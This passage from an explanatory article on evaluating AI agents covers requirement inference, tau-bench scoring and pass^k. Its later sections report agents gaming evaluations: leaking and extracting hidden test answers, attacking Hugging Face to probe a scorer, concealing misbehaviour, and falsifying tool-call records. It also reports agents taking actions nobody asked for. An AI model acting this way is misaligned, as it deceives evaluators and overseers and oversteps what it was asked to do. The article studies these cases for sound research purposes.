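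The feedback results suggest a more specific weakness in inferring a requirement from a reported problem. When the user reported a problem, the agents met the requirement behind it by the next submission in 45% of cases and one submission later in another 15%. In the remaining 40%, they still had not met it, although the same models met 84% of those requirements when the instruction stated them. The most common mistake was to fix only the reported case and still break the general rule, as a programmer might refund one double charge without changing the code that caused it.

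Writing a plan first didn't help. Kimi K3 completed 11 tasks with a separate planning stage and 14 without one. That difference could be chance, but the share of requirements it met also fell with planning, from 69% to 55%. Liu and colleagues found that agents often stopped gathering evidence too early in order to write the plan, then carried out a plan that covered only part of the task.

In 21 of 100 audited failed runs, the agent ran a test that printed the violation, but it never fixed the problem. In another 25, it replaced a rule documented by the project with one it made up. The audit included four small models that mostly failed too early to misinterpret anything, so these counts don't describe the strongest models alone.

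### Checking what the agent changed

An evaluator can also ignore the conversation and check what the agent did. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) does this for customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to change orders or flights, and it must follow a written policy. It succeeds if the final database matches the correct one.

This check doesn't depend on how the agent phrases its replies, and an agent can't pass by claiming to have made a change. But if the policy requires the agent to refuse, the correct database is the original one, so an agent that did nothing would pass, even if it did nothing for the wrong reason.

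A single success may be luck, so Yao and colleagues repeat each task and report pass^k, the probability that the agent succeeds in all k attempts. If pᵢ is the chance of success on task i, and there are N tasks, then

pass^k = (p₁^k + p₂^k + … + p_N^k) / N

An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^1 and a pass^4 of 50%. An agent with a 50% chance of solving each task has the same pass^1, but its pass^4 is only about 6%. Consistency alone isn't evidence of understanding, since the made-up agent that always deleted the old logs was also consistent.

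At launch, GPT-4o solved fewer than half the tasks. The successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025), added telecoms support, in which the agent has to guide a customer who also has tools. Leading models have since come close to the maximum on the older domains. Claude Opus 4.6 has the best scores on LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* and *Tau2 Retail* pages, at 99.3% and 91.9%, although these are the developers' own figures.

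Older scores may be unreliable. Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* explains that Princeton University's leaderboard dropped one agent because the worked examples in its prompt included tasks from the test, so the agent could have succeeded by copying. The tasks also contained errors, and *MAD-OPD* (2026) mentions more than 75 fixes to the airline and retail sets. When the target database is wrong, an agent can lose marks for doing what the customer asked.

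The newest text domain, banking, is much harder. Sierra, which developed the benchmark, reports in *τ-knowledge* that the agent has to search 698 documents for the relevant policies and that a task requires about 19 of them on average. The best model at launch in March 2026 had a pass^1 of 25.5%. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent leaderboard, now ranks Qwen3.8 Max first at 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%.

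Sierra also reports that GPT-5.5 had a pass^1 of 37.4% and a pass^4 of 20.6% over repeated runs. If the model had the same chance of success on every task, its pass^4 would be only about 2%. The model must therefore solve some tasks quite reliably and others almost never, so its failures aren't mainly random slips.

When Sierra gave the launch models the relevant documents directly, the best pass^1 was still only about 40%, so finding the right documents isn't the only difficulty. Many models completed the correct actions and then added others that nobody had asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer needed a replacement card.

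This is the opposite of the mistake in the payment example, where the agent did too little beyond the literal request. A general habit of doing more than the user asks would help in the payment example but cause mistakes in the bank example. To do well on both, the agent has to work out how much each goal covers.

### When the agent aims at the score

An agent that games its evaluation misses what the evaluator wanted, but it may understand well how the evaluator will score it. When METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in a ReAct scaffold, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested in that scaffold. In some runs, the agent's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about hidden tests. In another task, the agent extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

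METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts the cheating.

| Cheating counts as | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
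| Success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. The first counts only passing runs that stay within the task's rules, so it treats every run with cheating as a failure, although the agent might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. The last counts any passing score, so it gives the same credit for finding a hole in the test as for doing the work.

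Extracting a hidden answer is hard to explain as a misunderstanding of the scoring, because the agent has to find the information and recognise that it will help it pass. This could hardly happen by accident, whereas the empty retry.py could pass that way. But if exploits earned high scores during reinforcement learning, the agent may have learned a habit of looking for them wherever it finds a test.

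The two-by-two design could help test whether an agent has understood its goal, by varying whether the instruction forbids exploits and whether the scorer has a flaw the agent can find. An agent that cheats only when nothing forbids it is at least responding to the instruction, and may have thought exploits were allowed. One that cheats despite the ban, but only when the scorer has a flaw, is pursuing the score. One that keeps trying exploits after finding that none can work is probably following a habit.

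METR believes that scaffold prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, which may mean that some agents are unsure what the rules allow. METR also observed, or learned from OpenAI about, cases in which the model concealed misbehaviour. Concealment suggests that the model had information about what people would object to. If so, clearer rules might not be enough.

### Inferring a motive from the trace

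In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, examined about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' thoughts and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they conclude that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

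The blackmail experiments showed that a model's stated reasons are weak evidence on their own, but here the agents' behaviour supports the reasons they gave. They had already found a way to produce the answers, so stealing them would have gained little, yet they continued to investigate the scorer.

The agents believed that the scorer would also check how they obtained an answer, but Wijk and colleagues understand that it didn't. The agents' actions therefore make sense given this false belief. Gaming can show that an agent is trying to raise its score without showing that it understands how the scoring works.

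The investigators' data also lacked some of the communication, and they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of their own tool-call records. Many agents also expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so a passage that made their conduct look legitimate may have been written for the scorer. Passages that openly discuss cheating are harder to explain this way, because they would have counted against the agent.

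A claim about motive implies that the agent would have acted differently in other circumstances, and researchers can test this in a sealed copy of the environment. They could tell some agents, truthfully, that the scorer checks only the answer. If those agents submitted the answer and stopped, that would support the investigators' account. If they kept investigating the scorer, either they didn't believe the statement or the motive they wrote in their thoughts wasn't what drove them.
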